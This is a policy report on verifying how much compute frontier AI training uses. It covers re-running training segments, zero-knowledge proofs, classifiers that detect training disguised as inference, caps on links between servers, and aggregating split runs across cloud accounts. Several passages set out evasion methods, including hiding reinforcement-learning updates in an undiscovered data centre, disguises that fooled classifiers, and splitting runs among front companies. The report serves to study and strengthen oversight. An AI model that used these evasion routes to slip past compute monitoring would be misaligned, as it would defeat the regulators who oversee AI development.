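Even an honest developer usually can't repeat its own training exactly. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

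An AI chip runs thousands of small calculations at once and adds up the results in an order that can depend on which finishes first. Changing the order can slightly change the total because of rounding. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so these differences build up and two runs gradually diverge. Different types of chip also round and divide up the work differently, so an inspector with newer chips than the developer's might fail to reproduce a run that the developer reported honestly.

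One solution is to accept a near match. *SciCheck* compares the remaining difference with the distance the weights moved during the segment. A tolerance lets a dishonest developer make small changes, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to prove that no harmful data was used. It should matter less for checking total compute, because leaving out three training steps in ten ought to change the weights much more than rounding does, provided the segments are short.

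The other solution is to remove the differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, from 2024, addresses differences between chip types partly by training at higher precision. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), instead fix the order of operations. This slowed training of a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Developers often also split single layers of large models between chips, and the available settings for fixing the order there reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89%. The researchers propose new software to avoid that loss.

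### Checking without seeing the secrets

A re-run needs the data, code and weights, the things a developer most wants to keep from competitors. The data may also include private or licensed material. When a government checks a company on its own territory, inspectors working on the premises under a legal duty of secrecy should usually be enough to protect this material. Financial auditors handle valuable secrets in much the same way.

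Two rival governments would trust each other far less, so Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes of its transcript. Later it loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments, and reports whether they passed. Inspectors could use the same cluster to run other agreed tests on the model.

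Building a computing cluster that both the United States and China trust would be difficult, because each would worry about hidden flaws in the other's chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, suggests repeating each calculation on several different machines, so that compromising one design wouldn't be enough to cheat. It also proposes physical monitoring, and wiping the memory to prevent leaks. The cluster's hardware would have to be similar enough to the developer's to reproduce the developer's results, so it would need updating as the developer's chips changed.

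### Hardware that keeps its own record

Secure hardware could produce evidence during the run. Many chips can already block unapproved software from starting, or sign a statement of which software they are running. Baker and colleagues note that some of these features are common because they also protect customers from hackers. The features could let a chip certify its own log, but someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can often defeat its protections. Shavit's plan therefore includes inspections for tampering.

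Inspectors would not have to trust the AI chip if a separate device on the network cables recorded the data passing between servers. An inspector could later check whether a re-run of the declared work produced the same traffic. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a version that doesn't depend on any trusted processors. Inspectors could add some of these devices to existing clusters, but the strongest versions need redesigned equipment next to each chip. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances substantially.

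Passive recording should slow training very little, but no one has shown this on a cluster of 29,000 chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom chips secure enough for verification would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install. They argue for an alternative, so their estimate may be pessimistic.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that its training used exactly 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP while keeping the data, code and weights secret. The authority could check the proof in seconds and would not have to trust the developer's hardware.

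The trouble is the cost of making the proof. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues put it at about 500,000 times the cost of the training. For the example run this would be 7 × 10^31 operations, or about 3,800 years of work for Colossus 2. Measurements on smaller tasks are less extreme but still discouraging:

- *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM, which proves that a model produced its output correctly. For a model with 7 billion weights, the proof took 249 to 341 times as long as the calculation.
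- Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a small image-recognition network.
- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a light form of fine-tuning that changes few of the weights. Checking the proof of a step takes about 8 milliseconds.

Rounding is also a problem for proof systems because they work with exact whole numbers. Researchers first convert the model to a different kind of arithmetic, so the proof covers a close approximation of the training rather than the calculation the chips performed.

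Liang and colleagues prove something easier, which is how well a finished model does on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has fixed the weights. Proving the main operations takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, but the method doesn't show how much computing went into the training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only random samples of the run. The developer would publish hashes of its plan, data and starting weights, then hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network would record the traffic between servers. When an auditor picked a step, the developer would repeat it on ordinary chips, and a special program would prove that selected parts of the arithmetic, including the rounding, matched both the hashes and the recorded traffic.

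They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $4 million to $19 million for the example run, mostly for keeping the order of operations fixed. They expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months and list 13 problems to solve first. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training at several sites, so it would not apply to many current models. The paper's title describes a prediction more than a result, but proving samples of a run looks much more promising than proving an entire run.

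| Method | What it could establish about the declared run | Cost to the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | The total to within about a factor of two, if the records are honest | Very small | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' records | An upper limit on the total | Very small | Much of the data exists; access depends on the law or consent |
| Audited compute logs | The chip-hours used for the run | Logging systems and auditors | Proposed |
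| Re-running segments | That the declared steps produced the weights | Up to 19% more training time in tests | Prototypes for models of up to 2 billion weights |
| Snapshots on chips | That the transcript matches what the chips held | Short pauses, new built-in software | Designed only |
| Verification hardware | What ran on each chip or crossed each cable | New equipment, perhaps new chips | Basic security features exist; custom chips may take 6–10 years |
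| Zero-knowledge proofs of samples | That the pre-training followed the declared plan | 2–10%, estimated | Designed; demonstration perhaps three years away |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole run | The full calculation | About 500,000 times the training | Very small models only |

### Who would do the checking

California has begun to create a profession that could do some of this work. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Governor signed both in 2026 and ordered state agencies to speed up their introduction. Auditors on the registry assess whether AI systems comply with state law, which could reasonably include checking whether a model exceeded SB 53's threshold.

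As the governor's office describes them, neither law requires a developer to open its compute logs. If the legislature adopts the state's November recommendations on independent testing, it should say explicitly that verification includes the total compute used in training. Otherwise, an auditor might test the model thoroughly but rely on the developer's figure for that total.

An accounting firm could compare invoices, electricity bills and chip inventories, and could probably learn to audit compute logs. Re-running a segment of the run requires engineers who understand large-scale training, and most of them work for the companies under inspection. The field researching the stronger methods is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a meeting in May on verifying AI systems drew just over 100 researchers and engineers.

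A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can favour a lenient one, so a government could assign auditors from the registry and charge developers a fee. To deter lying, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include compute disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible into financial reports or another channel with real liability. Executives who might be held personally responsible for a false figure would have a strong reason to check the figures themselves.

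An international agreement would need its own inspectors. Shavit estimated that about 232 could catch runs of around 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, if there were 10 million chips and each inspector examined 1,000 a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. There are already about 20 million leading AI chips, so the agreement would need roughly twice as many inspectors as Shavit estimated, if the rest of the estimate holds. The inspection body would still be small, but the chips it inspected would need the snapshot software, which none of them has yet.

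## Recognising training that is disguised as other work

Suppose a company registers a site with 29,000 H100s and tells the authority that the chips answer customers' requests. The chip count is right, and nobody has declared a training run there. The authority still has to check whether the chips are doing inference.

Workload classification means inferring from outside measurements what kind of work a cluster is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which discusses how cloud companies could do this for regulators, suggests that the simplest method would look only at the type and number of chips a customer has rented. That identifies customers who could train a large model, but running a popular chatbot requires the same hardware.

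### What training looks like from outside

Besides running the model, training involves working backwards from the model's errors and updating the weights. These extra phases leave traces that an inspector can look for.

Network traffic is the clearest of these. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each copy of the model sends 1.34 terabytes of corrections after a training step and receives as much, which is about 270 gigabytes a second if a step takes 10 seconds. A group of 72 chips that produces 10,000 tokens per chip each second needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 200,000 times less, because the copies don't depend on one another.

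Training also differs from other work in how its power use changes from moment to moment. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update stands out most. The chip probably spends that phase mainly moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power briefly dips. All the chips in a pre-training run take each step together, so the dips should line up across the cluster, whereas copies of a model that serve different users are not synchronised. An ordinary electricity meter would miss the dips because it records totals over many minutes.

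Memory use is weak evidence of training, because a chip's memory can be nearly full during either training or inference. Training stores gradients and running averages for every weight, which usually take several times as much space as the weights. A busy inference server fills its spare memory with data from users' conversations.

| Measurement | Pre-training | Inference | Scientific computing |
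|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between servers | Very heavy, repeated at every step | Light, except when loading a model | Varies; often between neighbouring parts of a simulation |
| Power over time | High, with regular dips | Follows users' demand | Depends on the program |
| Memory | Weights, corrections and running averages | Weights and users' conversations | Often less full |
| Data in and out of the site | A large dataset in, little out until the end | Steady requests and answers | Large files at the start and end |

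*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds the number of chips and their steady use near top speed as signs of frontier training. Any one of these signs can mislead an inspector, because a simulation can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks and an inference service with a long queue can draw constant power.

### How well classifiers do

Two studies in 2026 tested whether software could combine such signs reliably. Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used only readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 867 training jobs (421 of them disguised), 352 inference jobs, and 185 other jobs, including physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and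 recorded five seconds at a time.

Both teams trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, and then tried to fool it. Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and retrained the classifier over five rounds, ending with 20 families of disguise. In the last round, whoever was hiding the training could study the classifier's inner workings.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
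|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | The chip itself, once a second | An outside probe, 10 million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine kinds of NVIDIA chip | One H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 jobs | 930 ordinary, 680 disguised |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2%, with disguised jobs included | 97%, on ordinary jobs |
| Hardest disguise, after training on examples of it | 100% detected | 86–100% detected |
| Hardest disguise, new to the classifier | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected, or 98–100% with an extra rule |

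The extra rule checks for the power dip a weight update causes. Gargiulo and Kulp added it because the classifier was missing this disguise, so the 98% is closer to a result against a known disguise than a new one.

In both studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect mixed a little training into long stretches of real inference, and trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Training this way is reasonable for adapting a finished model, but it is not the usual way to pre-train a large one. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also cut training speed by 28 to 69%, so the standard 100-day run would take about 140 to 325 days, or need 40,000 to 94,000 H100s to finish on time. Training spread over several chips was easier to recognise, and Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of it even with unfamiliar disguises. They tested no more than eight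 chips at once, but the result suggests that a run on thousands would be harder to hide than the single-chip figures imply.

False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, the classifier misclassified about 3% of the other jobs as training. At that rate, a site running only inference on 100,000 chips would have about 3,000 wrongly flagged at any moment. An inspector could ignore scattered flags and look for thousands of chips that stay flagged together, but that wouldn't help if the classifier consistently misclassified one popular service as training.

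The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud company can read the counters on its own chips, and a customer who rents them normally can't alter the readings, so cloud companies could start using such a classifier fairly soon. But a company that owns its chips can report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need chips with tamper-proof readings, signed reports and protected monitoring software. An outside probe avoids that problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

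An inspector can also check energy use. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them, and disguising the training cannot remove the extra calculation. However, a busy chip can draw the same power doing either, so the inspector also needs to know how many tokens the site really served. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden work could fit within the remaining uncertainty. Its worst-case measure of hidden computation is 1.16 if the inspector has only a power meter and has checked the declared number format. Further checks and assumptions reduce this to 0.059, but only if all of them hold. The inspector can narrow the uncertainty by re-running declared work to measure its energy use, but this requires far more access than reading a meter.

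### Why reinforcement learning blurs the distinction

Neither classification study lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, and measurements of power or traffic cannot show whether a model's answer is going to a customer or to a grader that scores it for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being reliable for regulation.

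This matters for a 10^26 FLOP threshold even if pre-training remains easy to recognise. A developer could truthfully report 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, then carry out 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning at a site registered for inference. SB 53 counts both, so the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and the model would be a frontier model. The undeclared reinforcement learning would take the standard cluster about 15 days.

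The most detailed version of the problem is in Clymer (2026), *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The post asks whether an agreement that allows inference but forbids training would slow a developer who cheats. Clymer supposes that inspectors monitor 95% of the developer's computing and that the other 5% is in a data centre they haven't found.

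1. Checks on inference sites mostly work by restricting communication between servers, because ordinary training needs so much of it.
2. Producing attempts for reinforcement learning needs very little, so the monitored chips can do it.
3. The hidden chips can then use the most informative attempts to calculate the updates.
4. The new weights go back to the monitored chips, and training continues at close to its usual efficiency.

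The 5% is an assumption. Clymer notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of 15%, and expects computing to be easier to count than missiles.

The last two steps are the weak ones, because they require moving weights into the racks and attempts out of them. If inspectors cap traffic at 100 kilobytes a second for each rack, a 3-gigabyte file takes more than eight hours to arrive. Developers normally update the model every few minutes during reinforcement learning, but Clymer thinks they could tolerate the delay. The file is that small only because Clymer assumes a model that can be divided into many independent parts. The full weights of a 500-billion-weight model, at two bytes each, would take 116 days to arrive at that rate. The plan therefore depends on splitting or compressing frontier models much more than developers are known to do.

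Getting the attempts out is also harder than the post suggests. Clymer assumes that inspectors re-run a sample of answers but can't explain about 1% of the output, so roughly 1% of the attempts could leave unnoticed. The post treats this as a small constraint, but it also cites a study in which results began to worsen when developers kept only one attempt in 16, or about 6%.

Clymer concludes that the prototypes available at the time would hardly slow training at all, and that any one of three stronger measures probably would:

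- **Accounting for more than 95% of the chips' work or memory.** Inspectors estimate how much the declared requests should have used and compare it with what the servers can do.
- **Erasing the servers' memory every few minutes.** New weights would disappear before they had finished arriving. Inspectors can check this by making the chips fill their memory with random-looking data and recite parts of it on demand.
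- **Re-running answers so accurately that less than 0.01% of the output remains unexplained.** Too few attempts could then escape to be useful.

Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways round these measures, unless AI was already speeding up their research. The post originally called the feasibility of all three measures an open question. In a later edit, Clymer judged that researchers could develop them at short notice, named memory accounting and re-running as the most promising, and expected prototypes of some within months.

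One reply to Clymer's post objects that re-running answers seems to require giving the model's weights to an adversary. Clymer agrees this is a big drawback and points to research on dividing a model into a small private part and a large part that is useless without it. Another reply proposes simpler checks. Inspectors could read internal documents, ban new releases, or confirm that a registered model fills so much of each chip's memory that training wouldn't fit beside it. Clymer accepts these as valid but was looking for measures that rival countries could use without trusting each other's existing hardware. A government dealing with companies on its own territory doesn't face that restriction, so the simpler checks are more useful to it than the post implies.

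### Capping the links between servers

An authority could also make large-scale training impractical at sites registered for inference by dividing the chips into groups just large enough to run one copy of the model and limiting the traffic between groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of this under the supervision of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Their procedure has three steps.

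1. The inspector proposes a limit of 1 to 10 megabits a second between servers, and the developer can ask for a higher one if its inference really needs it.
2. The developer installs the inspector's monitoring software and vouches that it covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings.
3. The inspector checks the records for traffic above the limit.

They used two servers, each with two of NVIDIA's older A100 chips, and ran several kinds of work.

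| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training language models (Llama 3.1 8B and a Mixtral model) | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
| The same Llama model with a low-communication method | Almost nothing, then bursts of 0.15–0.2 gigabytes a second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Generating short videos | Below 1 megabyte a second, with long gaps |

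An alert set at 1 megabyte a second distinguished the training from the inference, even for the low-communication version of the training, in which the servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic but did not measure how much a cap would slow training. They say a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would prevent the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, and they give a 100-fold slowdown as an example of what a sensible limit might do. A slowdown of that size would lengthen the standard run from 100 days to about 27 years.

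The effect of a cap of 1 megabyte a second seems to depend heavily on the training method. The ordinary training run sent more than 10 terabytes between the servers, which would take almost four months under the cap. The low-communication run sent about 100 gigabytes, which would take a little over a day. For a model this small, an alert that prompts an inspection might therefore be more useful than the cap. A frontier model has far more weights to exchange, so the cap should slow its training much more, but nobody has tried this at full scale.

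How low the limit can be set depends on what customers want to generate. Clymer calculates that Google's 480 trillion tokens a month came to about 20 kilobytes a second for each rack of 100 H100-equivalents, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second would be enough for text. It would be far too low for the image service in the prototype. Image generation at a constant 700 kilobytes a second would also set off the prototype's alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Loading a model exceeds the limit too, so the inspector has to allow for occasional large transfers or supervise them.

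A cap does not prevent training inside a group. At 40% utilisation, one rack of 72 GB300 chips would need 44 years to perform 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so this gap hardly matters for the present threshold. But one rack of Vera Rubin chips using 8-bit numbers could in theory reach 10^25 FLOP in under eight months, so if governments lower the threshold to 10^25, training on a single rack may soon become a concern. Some inference systems also spread one copy of a model over dozens or even hundreds of chips, and groups would have to be at least that big to accommodate them.

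The prototype's software runs on the developer's machines, so a dishonest developer could easily falsify the readings. A secure version would need a limiting device on every cable and inspections for extra cables. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, an engineering company, has built a prototype hardware limiter, and Clymer thinks governments could install secure limiters with a year's preparation. The cap would also rule out simulations that need fast links, so it suits only sites that do nothing but inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the cap may not work against reinforcement learning.

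### Re-running a sample of the answers

A stricter check requires the developer to explain the output leaving each group of servers. The inspector replays inference to show that nothing else produced that output, similar to how the previous section described replaying parts of a declared training run.

1. The developer freezes a copy of the model's weights and the software that runs it, and registers a hash of both.
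2. Devices on the cables record hashes of everything that enters and leaves the servers.
3. The inspector later picks some outputs at random.
4. The developer supplies the matching inputs, and a separate cluster runs the frozen copy on them.
5. If the result matches the recorded output, the inspector counts it as explained.

Checking a random sample of outputs keeps the inspector's work manageable. If 1% of the outputs came from something other than the frozen copy, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.01% did, the inspector would need about 30,000 checks for the same chance.

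This works only if the inspector can tell a false answer from a rounding difference. Any tolerance for rounding lets a dishonest developer hide other data in the answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes the tolerance by having the developer record the details that affect rounding, so an answer either matches exactly or fails. An earlier method gave consistent results but reduced the system's output by about 20%. According to the paper, the newer method avoids the settings that caused this slowdown and doesn't need identical chips, as long as the software avoids certain operations whose order can vary between runs.

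*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses a less strict standard, in which the inspector measures how well the permitted model predicts each answer instead of passing or failing it. Answers that the model predicts better have less room for a hidden message. This limits how much information a secret job could send out, even if the inspector can't prove that no such job is running.

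A match doesn't by itself show that the registered program is only doing inference. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* deals with this by limiting the size of each job, since inference divides naturally into small separate pieces in a way that frontier training can't. The paper argues that a data centre couldn't pass the check while training a frontier model, even with methods designed to evade it.

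The limits are based on what it takes to reproduce one answer. Anyone with the frozen copy can do this using a small amount of computing and the answer's input, which is about 2 megabytes for a million tokens. The table compares this with training on a trillion tokens, a small dataset by current standards. The data sizes come from one of the paper's authors, and the computing figures assume a model with 500 billion active weights.

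| What the inspector asks to reproduce | Data needed besides the frozen copy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to a million-token request | 2 megabytes | 10^18 FLOP |
| The result of training on a trillion tokens | 2 terabytes, a million times as much | 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three million times as much |
| One training step on a million tokens, partway through | 10–20 terabytes, 5–10 million times as much | 3 × 10^18 FLOP, three times as much |

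The last row covers a developer who tries to disguise training as a series of small jobs. Each training step could almost fit within the computing limit, but it has to start from the weights and running averages from the previous step. Those aren't in the frozen copy, so they count as input, and they are millions of times larger than the input limit allows. Compression could narrow the gap, but it would have to be extreme to close it.

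The frozen copy also helps detect reinforcement learning, because the weights change after every update and the registered version soon stops reproducing the model's attempts. This doesn't work if the developer can register new weights every few minutes, so an authority would have to limit how often developers register them or ask where each new version came from. Comparing outputs with the frozen copy also would not detect a developer using the registered model to write synthetic data for its successor, since every answer would match.

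### The access each check needs

| Check | What the inspector needs | Where it could work first |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the chips' own readings | Readings from the cloud company, or tamper-proof chips | Cloud customers |
| Classifier using a power probe | A probe on each chip it checks, and someone to guard it | Sites that accept resident inspectors |
| Cap on links | A device on every cable between groups, and searches for other links | Sites used only for inference |
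| Re-running answers | Recorders on every cable, registered models, and a cluster that both sides accept | Sites used only for inference, under close supervision |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) states that recording a site's traffic can't reveal chips that the inspector doesn't know about. Clymer's argument relies on such chips, so searches for hidden data centres still matter after every registered site has recorders. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* aims for equipment that inspectors could quickly add to existing data centres without waiting for new chips.

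AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that much simpler methods would be enough. Inspectors would question employees and examine the equipment by hand, as they do in other high-risk industries, and this would make secret training runs extremely difficult, according to the article. The argument is strong when a government has legal powers over the company. Engineers know whether a model's answers are going to customers or to a grader, which none of the instruments can measure, and a project's budget and records would usually show it too. The argument is weaker between rival countries, because a government running a secret project could choose which employees the inspectors meet.

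## Detecting runs split across time, accounts or sites

American banks have to report cash deposits over $10,000, so people who want to avoid the report sometimes split their cash into smaller deposits, which regulators call structuring. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 at a time on different days. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must add up one person's cash transactions across all its branches within a business day. Deposits on different days aren't added together, but a second rule bans arranging transactions to avoid a report. According to the examiners' manual of the FFIEC, a council of American bank regulators, the ban applies even if the customer uses several banks on several days.

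A developer could split a training run into jobs that each stay below 10^26 FLOP. This has little legal effect under California's SB 53, which counts all the training that goes into a model, wherever and whenever it happens. The developer benefits only if nobody adds the jobs together, and SB 53 doesn't require cloud companies to do so.

The parts of a split training run have to pass on or exchange the model's weights, which are very large files for a frontier model. This helps an inspector connect the parts, whereas separate cash deposits at a bank may have no such link.

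### Splits in sequence and in parallel

A developer can split a run in sequence by training for a while, saving the weights, and continuing in a new job, perhaps under another account or with another cloud company. The training hardly changes, so the split loses almost no efficiency. Data moves between jobs only at each handover. For a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights take up 1 terabyte, and the running averages that let training resume smoothly take up several times as much.

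A developer can split a run in parallel by running several jobs at once. Each job trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the copies regularly exchange corrections. The run finishes sooner, but the jobs have to keep communicating throughout. A developer can also combine the two methods.

### Adding up the cloud companies' records

The most detailed plan for catching such splits comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. It relies on five assumptions:

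- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
- These companies can record each job's chips, duration, network traffic and energy use without looking at the customer's code or data. They already collect most of this.
- They check who their customers are.
- They share records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of names to protect privacy.
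- A developer needs its model within about 18 months. A frontier run typically takes about 100 days, and a model that took three years or more would be out of date when it was finished.

Detection has two stages. In the first, the cloud company compares each job with three limits, which cover the total operations its chips could perform, their combined speed, and the bandwidth between servers. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or the customer declares it as training. A job that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training", and an undeclared job below all three is excluded. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations per job, because many small jobs can add up to a large one. They accept false alarms because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed run.

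The second stage takes one customer at a time and combines the jobs that the first stage flagged:

1. Within every possible period, add up the jobs that follow one another.
2. Add up the jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
3. Add up combinations of the two.
4. If a combined total reaches the legal threshold, or a combined speed exceeds its limit, put the customer on a list for inspection.

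As written, the procedure examines every subset of a customer's jobs, and 40 jobs have more than a trillion subsets. A running total would be enough to check the threshold, because adding another job never makes the total smaller.

The speed limit should be low enough that a frontier run below it would take three to four years. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, that is

10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

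or about 1,060 H100s at their maximum speed. This would put a great many honest customers on the list. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world, enough for nearly 15,000 groups of that size. The real number of customers would be much smaller, because a few companies hold most of the chips, but any sizeable inference service would qualify. Inspectors would then have to find out what each one was running.

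### What the plan catches and misses

Seferis and Fist argue that their method catches all the main kinds of evasion. Splitting a run into consecutive jobs doesn't change its total computation or speed, so the method's calculations give the same result. Disguising a job can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. Parallel jobs have to exchange corrections, and even if a developer cut this traffic 1,000-fold, the remaining traffic would still be large and would probably arrive at regular intervals.

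They say detection fails if the parallel jobs can train with almost no communication. For instance, a developer might train the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately and join them at the end. Researchers have reported success with this, but only far below frontier scale. Detection becomes harder still if each separate job can also be small.

The second problem is closer than the paper suggests, because the first stage can exclude small jobs before the second stage adds them up. A server with eight H100s can perform at most 3.8 × 10^23 operations in 18 months. It is far below the speed limit, and a job that uses only one such server has no traffic between servers. The first stage would therefore classify the job as "non-training", and the second stage would never count it, even if the same customer had 3,000 others like it. The simplest fix is to add up all of a customer's jobs,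 including the small ones.

The paper also supports the method only with argument. It reports no trial on real cloud records and notes that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training.

### Ten jobs of 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company rents 5,800 H100s and trains one model in ten jobs, each lasting 50 days. At 40% utilisation, each job performs 10^25 FLOP and then hands its weights to the next. The run takes 500 days, which is within the 18 months, and the total is 10^26 FLOP. (SB 53 applies only above that figure, so a few more steps would make the model a frontier model.)

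If a customer splits a training run into ten jobs, each at a tenth of the threshold, an authority that checks each job separately will not act. If it adds up the customer's jobs instead, it will see the total grow, but how soon it notices depends on what it adds up.

| End of job | Day | Operations used in training | Most the chips could have performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
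| 4 | 200 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 10 | 500 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

The operations used in training reach the threshold on the day the run ends, too late to stop it. But the cloud company usually knows only the number of chips and the hours they ran, so it would probably count the maximum number of operations they could have performed. That count reaches 10^26 on day 200, with 60% of the work still to do. The speed limit gives the earliest warning, because the company has more than five times the permitted number of chips and would be on the inspection list from the first day.

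A customer who trains ten unrelated models with 10^25 FLOP each uses the same total compute as one who splits a 10^26 FLOP run into ten equal jobs. To tell the two apart, an inspector has to know where each job's starting weights came from. If job 2 loads the file that job 1 saved, matching hashes prove the connection without revealing the weights. But changing a single weight would change the hash, so the authority should make the customer account for the starting weights of every large job, as Shavit proposed for declared runs.

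The result also depends on the accounts and places the company uses. The next table counts operations used in training.

| Arrangement of the ten jobs | Largest total visible for one customer in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Ten accounts belonging to one verified company | 10^26 |
| Several cloud companies that share records | 10^26 |
| Six jobs at home, four with a foreign provider that doesn't share records | 6 × 10^25 |
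| Six jobs on rented chips, four on the developer's own | 6 × 10^25 |
| One job every 110 days, for nearly three years | 5 × 10^25 |
| A different front company for each job | 10^25 |

Shared records only work if every provider gives the same customer the same identifier. If a developer splits a run among front companies, adding up each customer's compute would miss it unless identity checks find out who controls and pays for those companies. Banks have the same problem, despite having far more experience with it.

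### Chips and providers outside the records

The plan covers only developers who rent compute. SpaceXAI, Google, Meta and Huawei have large sites of their own. An authority would need audited compute logs for these developers, and it would have to combine those logs with the cloud records of any company that also rents.

The assumption of fewer than ten capable providers is reasonable for a whole frontier run, but many smaller cloud companies could host part of one, since a job of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. Seferis and Fist write that the precise number of providers isn't important. That is true of the arithmetic, but a developer could place a job with any provider outside the scheme, and the job would not be counted.

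The assumption furthest from being met is that cloud providers share records. Seferis and Fist say that providers do this only partially, and that the main obstacle is political because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) add in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the risk. An American law could not make a Chinese or Gulf cloud company hand over its records, and chip sales would show only that the company had the capacity for such a run.

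The 18-month limit looks generous at present. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains why developers don't train for years: a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and so overtakes the long one. Epoch AI now puts the longest sensible run at about 9 months. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula that also includes spending:

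longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. At current multiples (1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending), the result is about 4.5 months. If an international agreement slowed yearly growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, the result would be 740 days, or about 24 months. An 18-month window would then be too short, at the time when governments cared most about catching cheats.

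### How distant sites train one model

Parallel splits used to be impractical because the copies of a model had to exchange corrections after every step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges much less frequent.

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for many steps.
3. It works out how far its weights have moved and sends only the difference.
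4. The sites average the differences, update their weights, and start again.

Averaging the copies works because they are learning the same task from similar data, so their weights change in broadly the same direction and the average keeps most of the progress. The copies drift further apart the longer they train alone, but Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

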